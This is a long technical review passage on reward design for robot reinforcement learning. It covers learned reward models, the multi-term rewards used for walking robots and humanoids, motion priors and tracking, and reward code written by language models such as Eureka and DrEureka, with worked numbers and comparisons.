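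Other groups have begun to rely on Robometer. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trains robot policies inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen next. A world model doesn't store object positions that a formula could use, so the reward has to come from images. The paper uses Robometer's output as an upper bound for the rewards it tests, which assumes that Robometer is reliable without checking. It also compares reward models with the true outcomes of about 10,000 attempts in each of four groups of simulated tasks, and emphasises that failures scored as successes would teach a policy the wrong behaviour. The tasks come from the LIBERO benchmark, which is also in Robometer's training data, so good results there would be weak evidence of how well Robometer works in unfamiliar scenes.

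Reward models can also select training data instead of supplying the reward. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to pick 100 relevant clips from 615 unlabelled ones, then trained a policy to imitate them. On two tasks, success rates averaged 4.5 times those of the best other selection method. A wrong score does less damage here because the policy does not search for behaviour that exploits it.

### A learned value with a hand-written reward

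Physical Intelligence took a different approach in *π\*0.6* (2025), which improves a cloned vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and a short formula sets the reward at −1 for every step, 0 on success and a large penalty on failure.

A network learns a value function from these rewards. In a successful attempt with T steps, the return after t steps is −(T − t) without discounting. Dividing by T gives t/T − 1, which equals Robometer's p − 1 when p equals the progress label. The two systems therefore estimate almost the same quantity from video. Robometer's estimate becomes the learner's reward at every step, while *π\*0.6* uses its estimate only to judge whether an action went better than expected.

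The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, with an extra input that marks which ones were better than expected. On the robot, this input is always set to "better". The data also includes corrections by people who took over when the robot made a mistake. Physical Intelligence reports that the method more than doubled tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs, including making espresso and folding laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate.

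This arrangement is harder to exploit because success isn't determined by a model. Later outcomes can correct the value function if it is wrong about an action, whereas nothing in the training loop corrects Robometer if it scores a misplaced bowl as a success. Somebody has to mark every attempt, but people already had to be there to reset the scene in Robometer's bowl experiment, and pressing a key for success would have added little to their work.

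## Which rewards train walking robots today?

Engineers still write most of the rewards that train legged robots. Walking is easier to score than folding laundry because a simulator gives the robot's exact speed, joint angles and torques, which a formula can use directly. A model that scores camera images adds little. The main learned reward is a discriminator that scores how natural a movement looks, and it is used alongside a hand-written term for the task.

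Rewards for walking grew from a single number in 2004 to 20 or more weighted terms. By 2025 some teams had cut them to fewer than ten, but other teams were still publishing rewards with 17 to 21 terms in 2026.

### From speed alone to nine terms

In 2004, Nate Kohl and Peter Stone used reinforcement learning to make Sony's robot dog, AIBO, walk faster. They scored each gait on forward speed alone. This simple score was enough because the learner adjusted only 12 numbers, such as the length of the path each foot traced, within a gait that people had already designed. A bad choice of numbers made AIBO slow or unsteady, but the gait's design ruled out most stranger ways of moving.

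*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained neural networks in simulation to command every joint of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a large dog, and then ran them on the real machine. Separate networks learned to follow speed commands, to run fast and to get up after a fall. The reward for walking favored matching the commanded velocity and penalized torque, joint speed, slipping feet, tilt and abrupt commands. The penalties started small and grew during training, because a network that is penalized at full strength from the start may learn to stand still.

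Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk on rough ground in less than 20 minutes by simulating thousands of robots at once on one graphics processor. The earlier systems listed in their paper, *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took between 12 and 120 hours. The team also released its code, and many later projects copied the reward.

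"Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Rudin et al., 2021) trains the four-legged robot ANYmal with a weighted sum of nine reward terms. The main terms reward the robot for moving and turning at the commanded speeds and penalise movement in other directions. The rest penalise joint torques, joint accelerations, changes in the joint targets and collisions, and reward long steps. The paper uses the same reward for flat ground, slopes, stairs and obstacles. No term prescribes a gait, so the robot learned the order in which to place its feet during training.

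### What the common terms do

| Term | What it scores | What tends to go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | Match between actual and commanded speed | The robot stands still, which avoids most penalties |
| Body motion | Bouncing, rolling and pitching | The body rocks while it travels at the right speed |
| Orientation | Tilt of the torso | The robot walks with a lean |
| Feet air time | How long each foot stays off the ground | The robot shuffles in short, quick steps |
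| Torque and joint acceleration | Effort and sudden movement | The legs flail or vibrate |
| Action rate | Change from one command to the next | The motors jitter |
| Joint limits | Joints near or past the end of their range | Joints hit their mechanical stops |
| Contact | Thighs, knees or shins touching something | The robot drags parts of its legs |

The speed term is usually exponential. *Loco-Loco-RL* (Dowdy, Reizian and Chagas Vaz, 2026) rewards a small humanoid with 7·exp(−e/0.25), where e is the speed error in metres per second. A perfect match gives 7 per step, an error of 0.25 gives about 2.6, and an error of 1 gives about 0.13. A penalty of −e would also favour the right speed, but like the discriminator rewards that are always negative, it could give the robot a higher total reward for falling and ending the episode early.

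The air-time term subtracts a threshold from the time a foot spends off the ground. For the small humanoid, the threshold is 0.3 seconds and the weight is 5. If the robot receives this term at each landing, as is usual, a step of 0.4 seconds adds 0.5 to the reward and a step of 0.2 seconds subtracts 0.5. The same laboratory uses a threshold of 0.175 seconds for a four-legged robot, so the value doesn't carry over from one body to another. Rudin's team included their version because longer steps looked better, so it partly reflects a preference about how the gait looks, as well as guiding the robot towards walking.

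Removing all the effort and smoothness terms shows most clearly why they are needed. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a simulated four-legged robot by rewarding only speed tracking. It moved by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, and its feet struck the ground so hard that the researchers didn't try the policy on a real robot. Such behaviour can score well in a simulator that models contacts and motors imperfectly.

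Evidence for individual reward terms is mostly anecdotal. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) explain why they added some terms for the Go1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. They set the penalty for joints reaching their limits at 100 because, in earlier attempts, this had happened for a single step at a time. One joint past its limit for one step therefore cancels the reward from 20 steps of perfect speed tracking. The robot also scraped its lower legs along the ground when it walked backwards, until they penalised lower-leg contact. They also penalised the force at the feet, which lowered the risk of damaging the hardware.

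Booth and colleagues found practitioners using this kind of trial and error, which tends to leave older reward terms in place whether or not they are still needed.

### Learning the style from motion clips

Adversarial motion priors, which Peng, Ma and colleagues introduced for animated characters in 2021, replace the terms about how to move with a reward learned from recordings. As in other adversarial imitation, the reward comes from a discriminator, which here gives each pair of successive states a score D. Training pushes D towards 1 for recorded pairs and towards −1 for the robot's own, by minimising

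E_recorded[(D − 1)²] + E_robot[(D + 1)²]

plus a term that keeps the discriminator from changing too sharply around the recorded data. The style reward is then

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

A score of 1 gives the full reward of 1, a score of 0.5 gives 0.94, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. The midpoint is 0 because D is not a probability here. The curve is almost flat near D = 1, so a robot that already moves naturally loses very little reward by departing slightly from the recordings, for instance to take a corner that they don't contain.

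Escontrela's team applied the method to the A1, another four-legged Unitree robot. They took 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot, and fitted the movements to the robot's legs. The total reward was 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times a hand-written task reward, which scored forward, sideways and turning speed with exponentials. Training took 16 hours on one processor and covered 4 billion steps, or about 4.2 years of simulated walking.

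They compared this with the task reward alone and with the reward from Rudin's group, in which they counted 13 style terms. (The original paper gives nine terms in total, perhaps because the released code contains more.) They measured energy use by the cost of transport:

cost of transport = power / (weight × speed)

In simulation, the policy trained with the dog's motion followed the commanded forward speeds at a lower cost of transport than either alternative. On the real robot, it paced when commanded to move at 0.8 metres per second, trotted at 1.7, and completed a route with sharp turns.

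Compared with the evidence for most learned rewards, this is good evidence that the discriminator replaced the style terms. The task-only run shows that those terms were necessary, and the discriminator served the same purpose at least as well, without measuring torque. Shaking legs are easy to recognise from the joint angles and velocities in the recorded states, but a model that judges a few camera frames would probably miss them.

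The energy result is less conclusive, because the hand-written reward penalises torque among many other things, and a version tuned for energy use might have done better. The researchers also chose which dog movements to include and how much weight to give style relative to speed, and the task reward was still a formula.

Two later teams avoided the method for practical reasons and wrote their style terms by hand. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that adversarial training can be unstable and may reproduce only some of the recorded movements. With few recordings, they argue, it often fails on rough ground or at stepping sideways, because the recordings don't cover either. Dugar, Gadde and colleagues (2025), in *No More Marching*, worked with Digit, a humanoid whose knees bend backwards,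 which makes human recordings awkward to use.

### Following a recorded motion

Motion tracking also starts from recordings, but researchers write the reward formula by hand. DeepMimic (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) rewarded simulated characters for staying close to a reference clip at each moment. Many current humanoids learn to dance, jump and climb from rewards of this type.

The version in *BeyondMimic*, by Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), is short enough to give in full. For a chosen set of body parts, it measures the mean squared error in position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity, and adds up

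r_task = Σ exp(−error/σ²)

The sum has one term for each of the four kinds of error, each with its own tolerance σ, so it is at most 4 per step. If the tolerance for position were 0.3 metres, the position term would be about 0.89 when every body part was 0.1 metres off, and 0.37 when every part was 0.3 metres off. The full reward is this sum minus penalties for joints near their limits, abrupt changes of command and collisions between body parts.

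The program aligns the reference motion with the robot's horizontal position and heading before measuring position errors. Otherwise, a push that moves the robot half a metre to the left would distort every position error for the rest of the dance. A real humanoid learned sprints, cartwheels and jumping spins with one set of weights for all motions.

A tracking reward specifies what each chosen body part should do at each moment, while a motion prior only requires that the movement resemble something in the collection. Escontrela and colleagues say that tracking therefore leaves a robot less room to adapt a movement to a new task, but acknowledge that adversarial methods had generally fallen well short of tracking in quality on complex bodies. Liao and colleagues regain some flexibility after training by distilling their tracking policies into a diffusion model, a network that generates movements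 by removing noise in steps. They then steer the model towards waypoints or around obstacles with simple cost functions. These costs are also hand-written, but changing one doesn't require retraining.

Because the recording already shows the robot how to move, a tracking reward can leave out many terms about posture and gait.

### How the lists got shorter

*OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid with five reward terms to carry a chair to a platform, climb up using the chair, leap off and roll. Two terms reward body and object tracking, and the other three penalize abrupt commands, joint limit violations and self-collision. The reward weights are the same as BeyondMimic's and were not tuned.

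OmniRetarget attributes its short list of reward terms to the quality of its reference motion. A human and a robot have different proportions, so a program has to fit the recorded movement to the robot's body, which is called retargeting. Common methods leave errors in which feet slide along the floor or hands sink into a box. Engineers then add reward terms for foot contact, slipping and air time so that the robot doesn't copy these errors. OmniRetarget instead addresses them during retargeting. It preserves the spatial relations between body, object and ground as well as it can, while requiring that feet on the ground stay in place, surfaces don't pass through each other and joints stay within their limits.

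To test the explanation, the researchers trained policies on references from four retargeting methods and kept the reward and all the training settings the same. The success rates in simulation were:

| Retargeting method | Moving objects | Crossing terrain |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMimic | 3.9% | 51.8% |
| GMR | 50.8% | 78.9% |
| PHC | 71.3% | 52.6% |
| OmniRetarget | 82.2% | 94.7% |

With the same short reward, better reference motions greatly improved success rates. On movements without objects or terrain, OmniRetarget and an existing high-quality set of references both reached 100% success. The test doesn't show whether extra reward terms would have made the poorer references work. It also counted an attempt as a success if the robot stayed close enough to its own reference, so a robot could move the box sensibly and still fail because its reference was physically impossible.

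Robots that follow speed commands have no reference motion to clean up. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained such robots with fewer than ten reward terms, where they say 20 or more had been usual. The robot is rewarded for matching the commanded linear and turning speeds, for lifting its swinging foot to the right height, and for each time step without a fall. It is penalized for unusual joint positions, a tilted torso, crossed or twisted feet, and abrupt motor commands. There are no separate terms for torque, joint acceleration or foot slip. Two models of humanoid learned to walk with nearly the same reward in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the policies then worked on the real machines.

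Randomised physics probably replaces some of the missing penalties. The simulator varied friction, mass, motor gains and the delay before a command took effect, put rough ground under the robots and pushed them every few seconds. A trick that depends on one exact value of friction no longer raises the reward when friction changes between episodes, so the engineer has less need to penalise it. The program also trained on mirror images of the robot's experience, which discourages limping without a separate penalty.

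Randomisation probably isn't the whole explanation. Escontrela's team also varied friction, mass and motor gains, but their policy without style terms apparently still vibrated. Seo and colleagues compared learning algorithms, so their experiments don't show how much better or worse the same robots would have walked with 20 reward terms.

The randomisation ranges need tuning too. On their robot, Cha's team measured an error in forward speed of 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with ranges in between. An engineer who deletes a penalty and relies on randomised friction still has to know which friction values are plausible.

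### Rules in place of penalties

Rules about when an episode ends have replaced some penalties. Seo's episodes end if a humanoid touches the ground with its torso or any other part except its feet. The two Dowdy papers penalize contact by parts of the leg, and each penalty has a hand-chosen weight.

Ending the episode when the robot falls penalises the fall without a separate weighted penalty term, because the robot loses the rewards it would have earned later. With the discount of 0.97 that Seo and colleagues use for walking, a robot that earns r per step loses up to r/(1 − 0.97), or about 33 steps' worth of reward.

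That only works if the expected future reward is positive. Suppose a robot that is just learning to walk earns 0.3 per step for speed and loses 0.5 per step in penalties. Staying upright forever would give it a discounted return of about −6.7, so it would do better to fall at once. A bonus of 1 for each step without a fall raises the return to about +26.7. Seo and colleagues include such a bonus and raise the penalties only as episodes get longer, much as ANYmal's penalties grew in 2019.

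An attempt can also end without failure. Rudin's simulated robots restarted every 20 seconds so that they would meet new terrain. If the learner had treated these time limits like falls, it would have underestimated the value of walking well. The program therefore added the estimated future reward whenever time ran out.

Termination can also distort behaviour. On rough ground, the small humanoid in *Loco-Loco-RL* often slowed down or stepped away from height changes, and sometimes ignored its speed command altogether. Dowdy and colleagues think the policy had learned to prioritise avoiding termination over following the command. This protected the hardware but limited where the robot could go.

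In motion tracking, the rule ends an attempt when the robot strays too far from the reference. BeyondMimic checks the height and tilt of the torso and the height of the hands and feet. The limits are design choices. For a backflip off a wall, Yang's team had to loosen the limit for hands and feet from 0.25 to 0.5 metres and stop scoring the angle of the feet, because a robot's rigid foot has to meet the wall differently from a human foot. The real robot then succeeded five times out of five.

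A limit on the commands can take over from a penalty as well. Seo and colleagues set the range of each joint command so that the target position can't lie beyond the joint's physical limit, and their walking reward has no term for joint limits. Liao and colleagues deliberately leave the commands unclipped, because their motors are soft and a target well past the desired position is a way to ask for more torque. They keep the penalty. (Seo's team later found that training was stable without the bounds, once everything else was working.)

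Two other methods make the limits explicit. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) lets the engineer state limits, such as a maximum torque, in physical units and uses a learning algorithm that tries to respect them. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) converts violations into a probability of termination, so larger violations cancel a larger share of all future reward. The engineer still decides what to limit, but a torque limit in newton metres is easier to get from a motor's data sheet than a penalty weight such as 0.0005.

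### The long lists of 2026

Long lists of reward terms are still in use. The table counts each separately scored quantity as one term, so BeyondMimic's tracking formula has four. By that rule, OmniRetarget has nine terms rather than the five it reports, because it scores four errors for the body and two for the object.

| Source | Year | Robot and task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | 2021 | Four-legged, speed commands | 9 |
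| Liao and colleagues | 2025 | Humanoid, recorded motion | 7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2025 | Humanoid, recorded motion with objects | 9 |
| Seo and colleagues | 2025 | Humanoid, speed commands | Fewer than 10 |
| Dowdy and Chagas Vaz | 2026 | Four-legged, speed commands | 19 |
| Dowdy and colleagues | 2026 | Small humanoid, speed commands | 17 |
| Cha and colleagues | 2026 | Full-size humanoid, speed commands | 21 |

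The long lists in these papers prescribe more than Rudin's did, though a handful of papers is too few to tell which kind of list is more common. Both Dowdy papers reward the pattern in which the feet touch the ground, with a weight of 10. On the Go1, matching the commanded forward and sideways speed has a weight of only 5. With that list, the Go1 followed speed commands about as well as Unitree's own controller and stayed on its feet through three increasingly hard kicks.

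TOCABI, a humanoid 180 centimetres tall and weighing 100 kilograms, has the longest list of reward terms. Four terms concern speed and heading, 11 concern the quality of the motion and six are regularisation terms. The weights on motion quality add up to 8.78, while those on matching the commanded speeds add up to 4.6. One regularisation term penalises landing forces above 1,100 newtons, only slightly more than the robot's weight. Hard landings can damage a robot this heavy, and simulators don't account for that damage unless someone adds a penalty for it.

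Cha's team also score TOCABI's feet against a path that comes from a formula instead of a recording. The formula is based on a rule from Marc Raibert's work on legged robots in the 1980s, and sets step length to the commanded speed times the step duration. At 0.6 metres per second, a step takes 0.67 seconds and covers 0.4 metres. When the researchers left out this reference, the robot moved jerkily and balanced poorly, especially sideways.

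TOCABI also shows that better randomisation does not always make long lists of reward terms unnecessary. The paper's main contribution is a stronger form of randomisation, in which a different random neural network disturbs the joint torques in each episode, but training still used all 21 reward terms. On a soft mat, with altered feet and extra batteries, the robot walked steadily under policies trained this way and collapsed under those trained with ordinary randomisation.

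Motion trackers can have long lists of reward terms too. *ECHO* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns written instructions such as "a man kicks forward" into reference movements and trains a humanoid to follow them. Nine of the reward's 17 terms score tracking, and the other eight cover survival, foot timing and smoothness. The text also describes a penalty on hard landings, which is missing from the list of weights. The paper's reason for adding terms is that tracking alone often produces destructive forces. Another possible reason is the quality of the references, which come from a generator trained on motions fitted to the robot with GMR. In Yang's comparison, GMR was one of the methods that left sliding feet and hands inside boxes. The real robot completed all 80 trials of four upper-body commands, such as punching and waving.

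Three of the *ECHO* researchers list LimX Dynamics, which makes legged robots, as an affiliation, though their experiments used a Unitree humanoid. The paper is some evidence of how a robot maker's researchers train robots in 2026, but it doesn't show what any company uses for its products.

The 2025 Digit paper, with two authors from the robot's maker, Agility Robotics, shows why researchers with plenty of simulation may still want hand-written reward terms. A humanoid that moves boxes between nearby shelves has to reach a position and face the right way. When trained on speed commands, it marches on the spot and turns like a soldier. Dugar and colleagues rejected a plain success reward as too sparse and found separate terms for position and direction very hard to balance.

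Their solution was to imagine a set of points fixed to the robot and a matching set at the target, and to reward exp(−w·d), where d is the mean squared distance between matching points. For points spread evenly around the robot,

d = (distance to target)² + 2I(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle still to turn and I is the mean squared distance of the points from their centre. If the points lie on a circle with a radius of half a metre, I is 0.25, so facing the wrong way costs as much as being one metre from the target. The designer balances walking against turning by choosing the size of the circle. In simulation, the robot moved more efficiently than with controllers based on speed commands, and the policy transferred to the real Digit.

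The team combined that new task term with style and regularisation terms taken directly from earlier work. *Loco-Loco-RL* likewise follows the reward design of its laboratory's previous papers. Reusing earlier rewards makes sense when each test is slow. Training the small humanoid took about 80 hours, so removing each of its 17 reward terms in turn and retraining each time would take about 57 days on the same processor. At 15 minutes a run, the same test would take just over four hours.

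## What changes when a language model writes the reward code?

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions as computer code. The code looks like an engineer's work, with a few weighted terms for distance, speed or smoothness that anyone who reads Python can inspect and edit. But it comes from a search that trains robots with many candidate formulas and keeps whichever works best. The reward is neither hand-written nor learned in the usual sense, which would mean fitting its parameters to demonstrations, comparisons or videos.

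Reward code written by a language model most closely resembles the evolved reward in Capture the Flag, where a search set only the weights on the reward terms. A language model can also choose the terms and decide how to combine them.

### From templates to free code

*Language to Rewards* (2023) left much of the work to engineers. As *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes it, a language model first fills in a template that describes the desired motion, then turns the description into calls to reward functions that engineers have already written. For a running humanoid, the code can be as short as three calls, which set the torso height to 1.1, the speed to 3.6 and the angle to the target to 0. The method can't reward anything that engineers haven't written a function for.

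Text2Reward, from the same year, dropped the ready-made functions. According to *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), its language model writes a complete dense reward from a goal in plain language and a compact description of the simulator's programming interface. A person can then describe how the trained robot fails, and the model revises the code. The tutorial reports that these rewards often matched or surpassed those of human experts on robotics benchmarks.

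### The Eureka loop

Eureka automates the trial and error that most practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey did by hand. It works as follows:

1. The program gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. It leaves out any existing reward code.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Each must report its terms separately as well as their total.
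3. The program trains a policy with each candidate and measures it with a task score that people have supplied, such as how fast a humanoid runs.
4. It takes the best candidate and compiles a text summary of its training: the value of every term at regular intervals, the task score and the length of the episodes.
5. GPT-4 receives that candidate and its summary, and writes 16 new versions.

The program does five runs per task, each starting from scratch and lasting five rounds, and tries up to 400 formulas in total.

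The summary in step 4 lets the model diagnose individual terms. In one humanoid run, the reward was exp(v) + exp(h), where v is forward speed and h is torso height. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 responded that posture had little influence. It changed the terms to exp(v/5) and exp(h/10) and added a penalty on large actions. At the speed where the old term gave 204, the new one gives about 2.9. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The new height term varies even less than the old one, so the gain probably came from the other changes.

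### How it compared with human formulas

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as running or opening a cabinet, and 20 needed two robot hands. They compared the results with the reward formulas that reinforcement-learning researchers had written for the benchmarks.

Eureka did at least as well as the human-written reward on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), made up of all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. The headline result, that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, therefore counts ties as wins.

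The average gain was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the task score alone and 1 is the result with the human formula. Because a few scores were very high (one cabinet formula reached almost 12), the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit makes the average more conservative, but the lower limit would hide any result worse than training on the task score alone.

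The benchmark designers had tuned the training settings to suit the human formulas, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka's entry was the best found in a search over hundreds of formulas, and the human formulas got no comparable search. The people who wrote them presumably tried several versions, but nobody knows how many. A program that only adjusted the weights of the human formulas over 400 training runs would have been a useful baseline.

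In ablations, the average score on the nine standard tasks fell by 28.6% when the summary contained only the task score and not the individual terms. Sampling 32 first attempts did worse than two rounds of 16, so revision helped even when the total number of attempts was the same. With the older GPT-3.5, scores were lower but still matched or exceeded those of the human formulas on most of the standard tasks.

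The search also improved reward formulas that people had started. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, the benchmark's own reward led to success in 11% of attempts, and Eureka's revision reached 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward, which fits the mistakes Booth's participants made.

### Readable code that nobody would write

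Most of Eureka's formulas on the standard tasks correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively yet performed much better. The winning cabinet formula adds exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. This term is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,440 at 0.39, the point that counts as success. The other two terms, for reaching and grasping the handle, cannot exceed 1 each, so they guide the hand at first but become irrelevant once the drawer moves.

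Another formula, for turning an object in a simulated hand, contains a mistake. A comment in the code gives the range of a misalignment measure as 0 to 1, but the measure can fall to −1, so an object half a turn from its target can get the same orientation score as one that matches it. The formula still scored 1.45 on the scale where the human-written one scores 1. An engineer who reviewed this code would probably have rejected it, but the search kept it because the policy trained well.

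A readable formula is therefore less of a safeguard than it sounds. Readability helps if somebody checks what the terms do, but the search selects formulas for their training results, which can depend on quirks of one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues found this kind of overfitting in rewards that people had tuned.

### Pen spinning

Eureka's best-known result is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen through its fingers. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward from Eureka. It then trained with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that together make up a spin, and learned to spin the pen for many consecutive cycles. A hand trained on the spinning sequence from the start never completed one cycle.

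Ma and colleagues describe tasks like pen spinning as previously out of reach for manual reward engineering. Their pen experiment shows that the order of training, which people chose, was decisive. It doesn't test whether a hand-written reward would have failed, because every policy in it used Eureka's reward.

### What people still supplied

The task score matters most because it determines which reward formulas are kept. Some scores are simple, such as the distance a robot covers. The score for stacking two blocks requires both to be within 0.07 of their targets and checks their heights. In all but one of the two-handed tasks, the score is a success test, so the engineer still writes the outcome reward and the search supplies the shaping terms. This is the optimal-reward problem that Singh, Lewis and Barto described. Eureka adopts their definition and uses a language model to propose the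 candidate formulas.

People also built the simulator and named its variables. The model can write a penalty on the distance between a fingertip and a kettle handle only because the simulator's code already contains both positions under recognisable names.

A score can also leave out things people care about. In a separate experiment by Ma and colleagues, a person watched a humanoid run and described in everyday language how it should move instead. This description replaced the automatic summary. The humanoid then ran more slowly (5.58 against 7.53), but 15 of 20 viewers preferred its gait.

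### Safety instructions and real robots

A year later, much of the same team tried to move such policies onto real robots. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) first tested an ordinary Eureka reward on the four-legged Go1. In simulation, the policy ran at 1.83 metres per second, close to the target of 2, but it dragged three feet and a hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

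The selection score had caused the problem. It measured speed in simulation, where straining the motors or moving unnaturally does no harm, so a candidate with penalties for such behaviour tended to lose to one without them. The researchers could have added penalties to the winning formula afterwards, but somebody would then have had to choose the weights.

They put the requirements into the prompt instead. It says that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, that the torso should stay level at a height of about 0.34 metres, and that the legs should move smoothly and avoid their joint limits. GPT-4 turned this into

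r = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5g) · L · exp(−0.1Δa)

where g measures tilt, Δa is the change from the last action, and L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. There is one factor for the speed and one for each requirement in the prompt. The human formula for the same robot has 12 terms.

Multiplying the reward terms, which engineers rarely do for walking robots, keeps the reward for standing still low. A robot that stands still and perfectly upright gets exp(−2), or about 14% of the maximum. It would get 83% if the five factors were added with equal weights.

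DrEureka also automates the choice of ranges for randomising the simulator's physics. It changes one setting at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which the first policy still works. GPT-4 then picks narrower ranges within those limits. The researchers trained policies on 16 such sets of ranges and tested every policy on a five-metre track.

| Reward | Randomised physics | Real speed (m/s) |
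|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instructions | None | 0 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Chosen by engineers | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Chosen by GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| Written by engineers | Chosen by engineers | 1.32 |

With the same physics ranges, the machine-written reward and the human one performed almost equally well. Most of the advantage in the bottom rows came from the ranges. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without the limits from the first policy, 15 of the 16 policies made the robot move too violently to be run safely. The engineers' policy was also at a disadvantage because it had trained at various speeds, while the others had trained only at the speed used in the test.

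DrEureka's best policy turned a cube in a real robot hand nearly three times as far in 20 seconds as the human-designed one did (9.39 radians against 3.24). The average DrEureka policy turned it 4.67 radians and held it for only 16 seconds. Ma and colleagues could not tell in simulation which policy would be best, so a team would have to test them all on the hardware.

The Go1 also learned to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no earlier reward to copy. It stayed on for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory and for over four minutes outdoors. The GPT-4 prompt for this task was more specific about the formula, with an instruction to keep penalties small and a suggested weight of about 0.00001 for torque. An engineer was therefore still choosing a weight, but in the prompt instead of the code.

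### A model's judgement as a potential

A language model can also supply shaping without writing a formula. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (June 2026), Müller and Kudenko have a small vision-language model compare pairs of camera images and choose the one closer to the goal. They fit a network to these choices, as in RL-VLM-F, but use its output as the potential Φ in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of as the reward. They keep the task's own success reward.

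Suppose the arm has to open a drawer and earns 1 for every step the drawer is open. The network wrongly rates hovering beside the drawer 3 and the open drawer only 1. Adding these ratings directly to the reward gives hovering 3 per step and the open drawer 2, so the arm learns to hover. Using the ratings as a potential with γ = 0.99 gives hovering 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03 per step and the open drawer 1 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.99. The arm still gets a bonus for moving to the wrong place, but only on arrival, and it loses that bonus when it leaves.

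The potential is zero at the end of an episode, so the shaping theorem applies, and errors in the ratings can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko also compress the ratings into the range from 0 to 0.9 so that a step into the goal always brings a positive reward.

This tolerance for error makes small models usable. The two tested have 16 and 8 billion parameters and run on a single graphics card. They chose correctly 48% to 75% of the time on the seven simulated tasks, where always picking the same image would score 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of what it showed.

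Even so, on all seven tasks the arm learned faster than with the success reward alone. With 59% of labels correct, it learned to press a button faster than it did with a hand-written dense reward. The improvement was slight on two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. Using the ratings directly as reward hurt learning on three tasks, including button pressing.

A further test replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Among labels that were more accurate than chance, those that were at least 60% accurate sped up learning. When every label was wrong, the arm learned to open a door more slowly at first than with the success reward alone, but eventually did better. The researchers suspect that even a misleading potential makes the arm explore more. If so, some of the benefit on the other tasks may not come from what the model recognised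 in the images.

### Has the designer gone?

This work can be read as automating the human designer's work. Eureka uses the same prompts for every task, and its formulas improve with more rounds of search. Later projects extend the search. *ROOT* (2026) cites RF-Agent, which organises the search as a tree, and Revolve, which uses human feedback. *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of reward code.

The practicality of this approach depends on how long each candidate reward takes to test. One Eureka run trains 80 policies, which took less than a day on eight graphics processors. For a humanoid that learns to walk in 15 minutes, 80 candidates would take 20 hours. For the small humanoid that needed 80 hours of training, they would take about nine months on the same processor. On a real arm that practices for 45 minutes per candidate, they would take 60 hours, and somebody would have to keep resetting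 the scene. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this by having a model rewrite the robot's policy code after every trial, with no reinforcement learning, but its peak performance is lower on tasks where large-scale training helps.

The other limit is the selection score, which is easy to write for running speed but hard to write for folding a shirt. A model that scores video could provide it, but the search would then inherit that model's errors and favor formulas that exploit them. Without safety instructions, Eureka produced a dragging gait, which shows how quickly a search can find behavior that scores well but isn't what people want. The potential-based method doesn't need a selection score or repeated training, but it still needs a success test.

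One interpretation is that language models now write reward code because the hand-written form has proved so useful. A formula takes almost no time to compute, which matters when a robot practises for billions of steps, and it can penalise torques that a camera can't detect. An engineer can also delete one term without retraining a reward network.

But the form of these rewards is weak evidence that the form is good, because the prompts asked for it. Eureka's instructions require Python code with separate terms and recommend exponentials with adjustable scales, and GPT-4 had learned to program from human code. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* summarises a comparison by Klissarov and colleagues (2025), which found that reward code matched the intended task better than scores based on the similarity between a state and a goal. The main limitation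 of reward code was its need for useful symbolic descriptions of the environment. Reward models fitted to a language model's preferences worked best overall, although they were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

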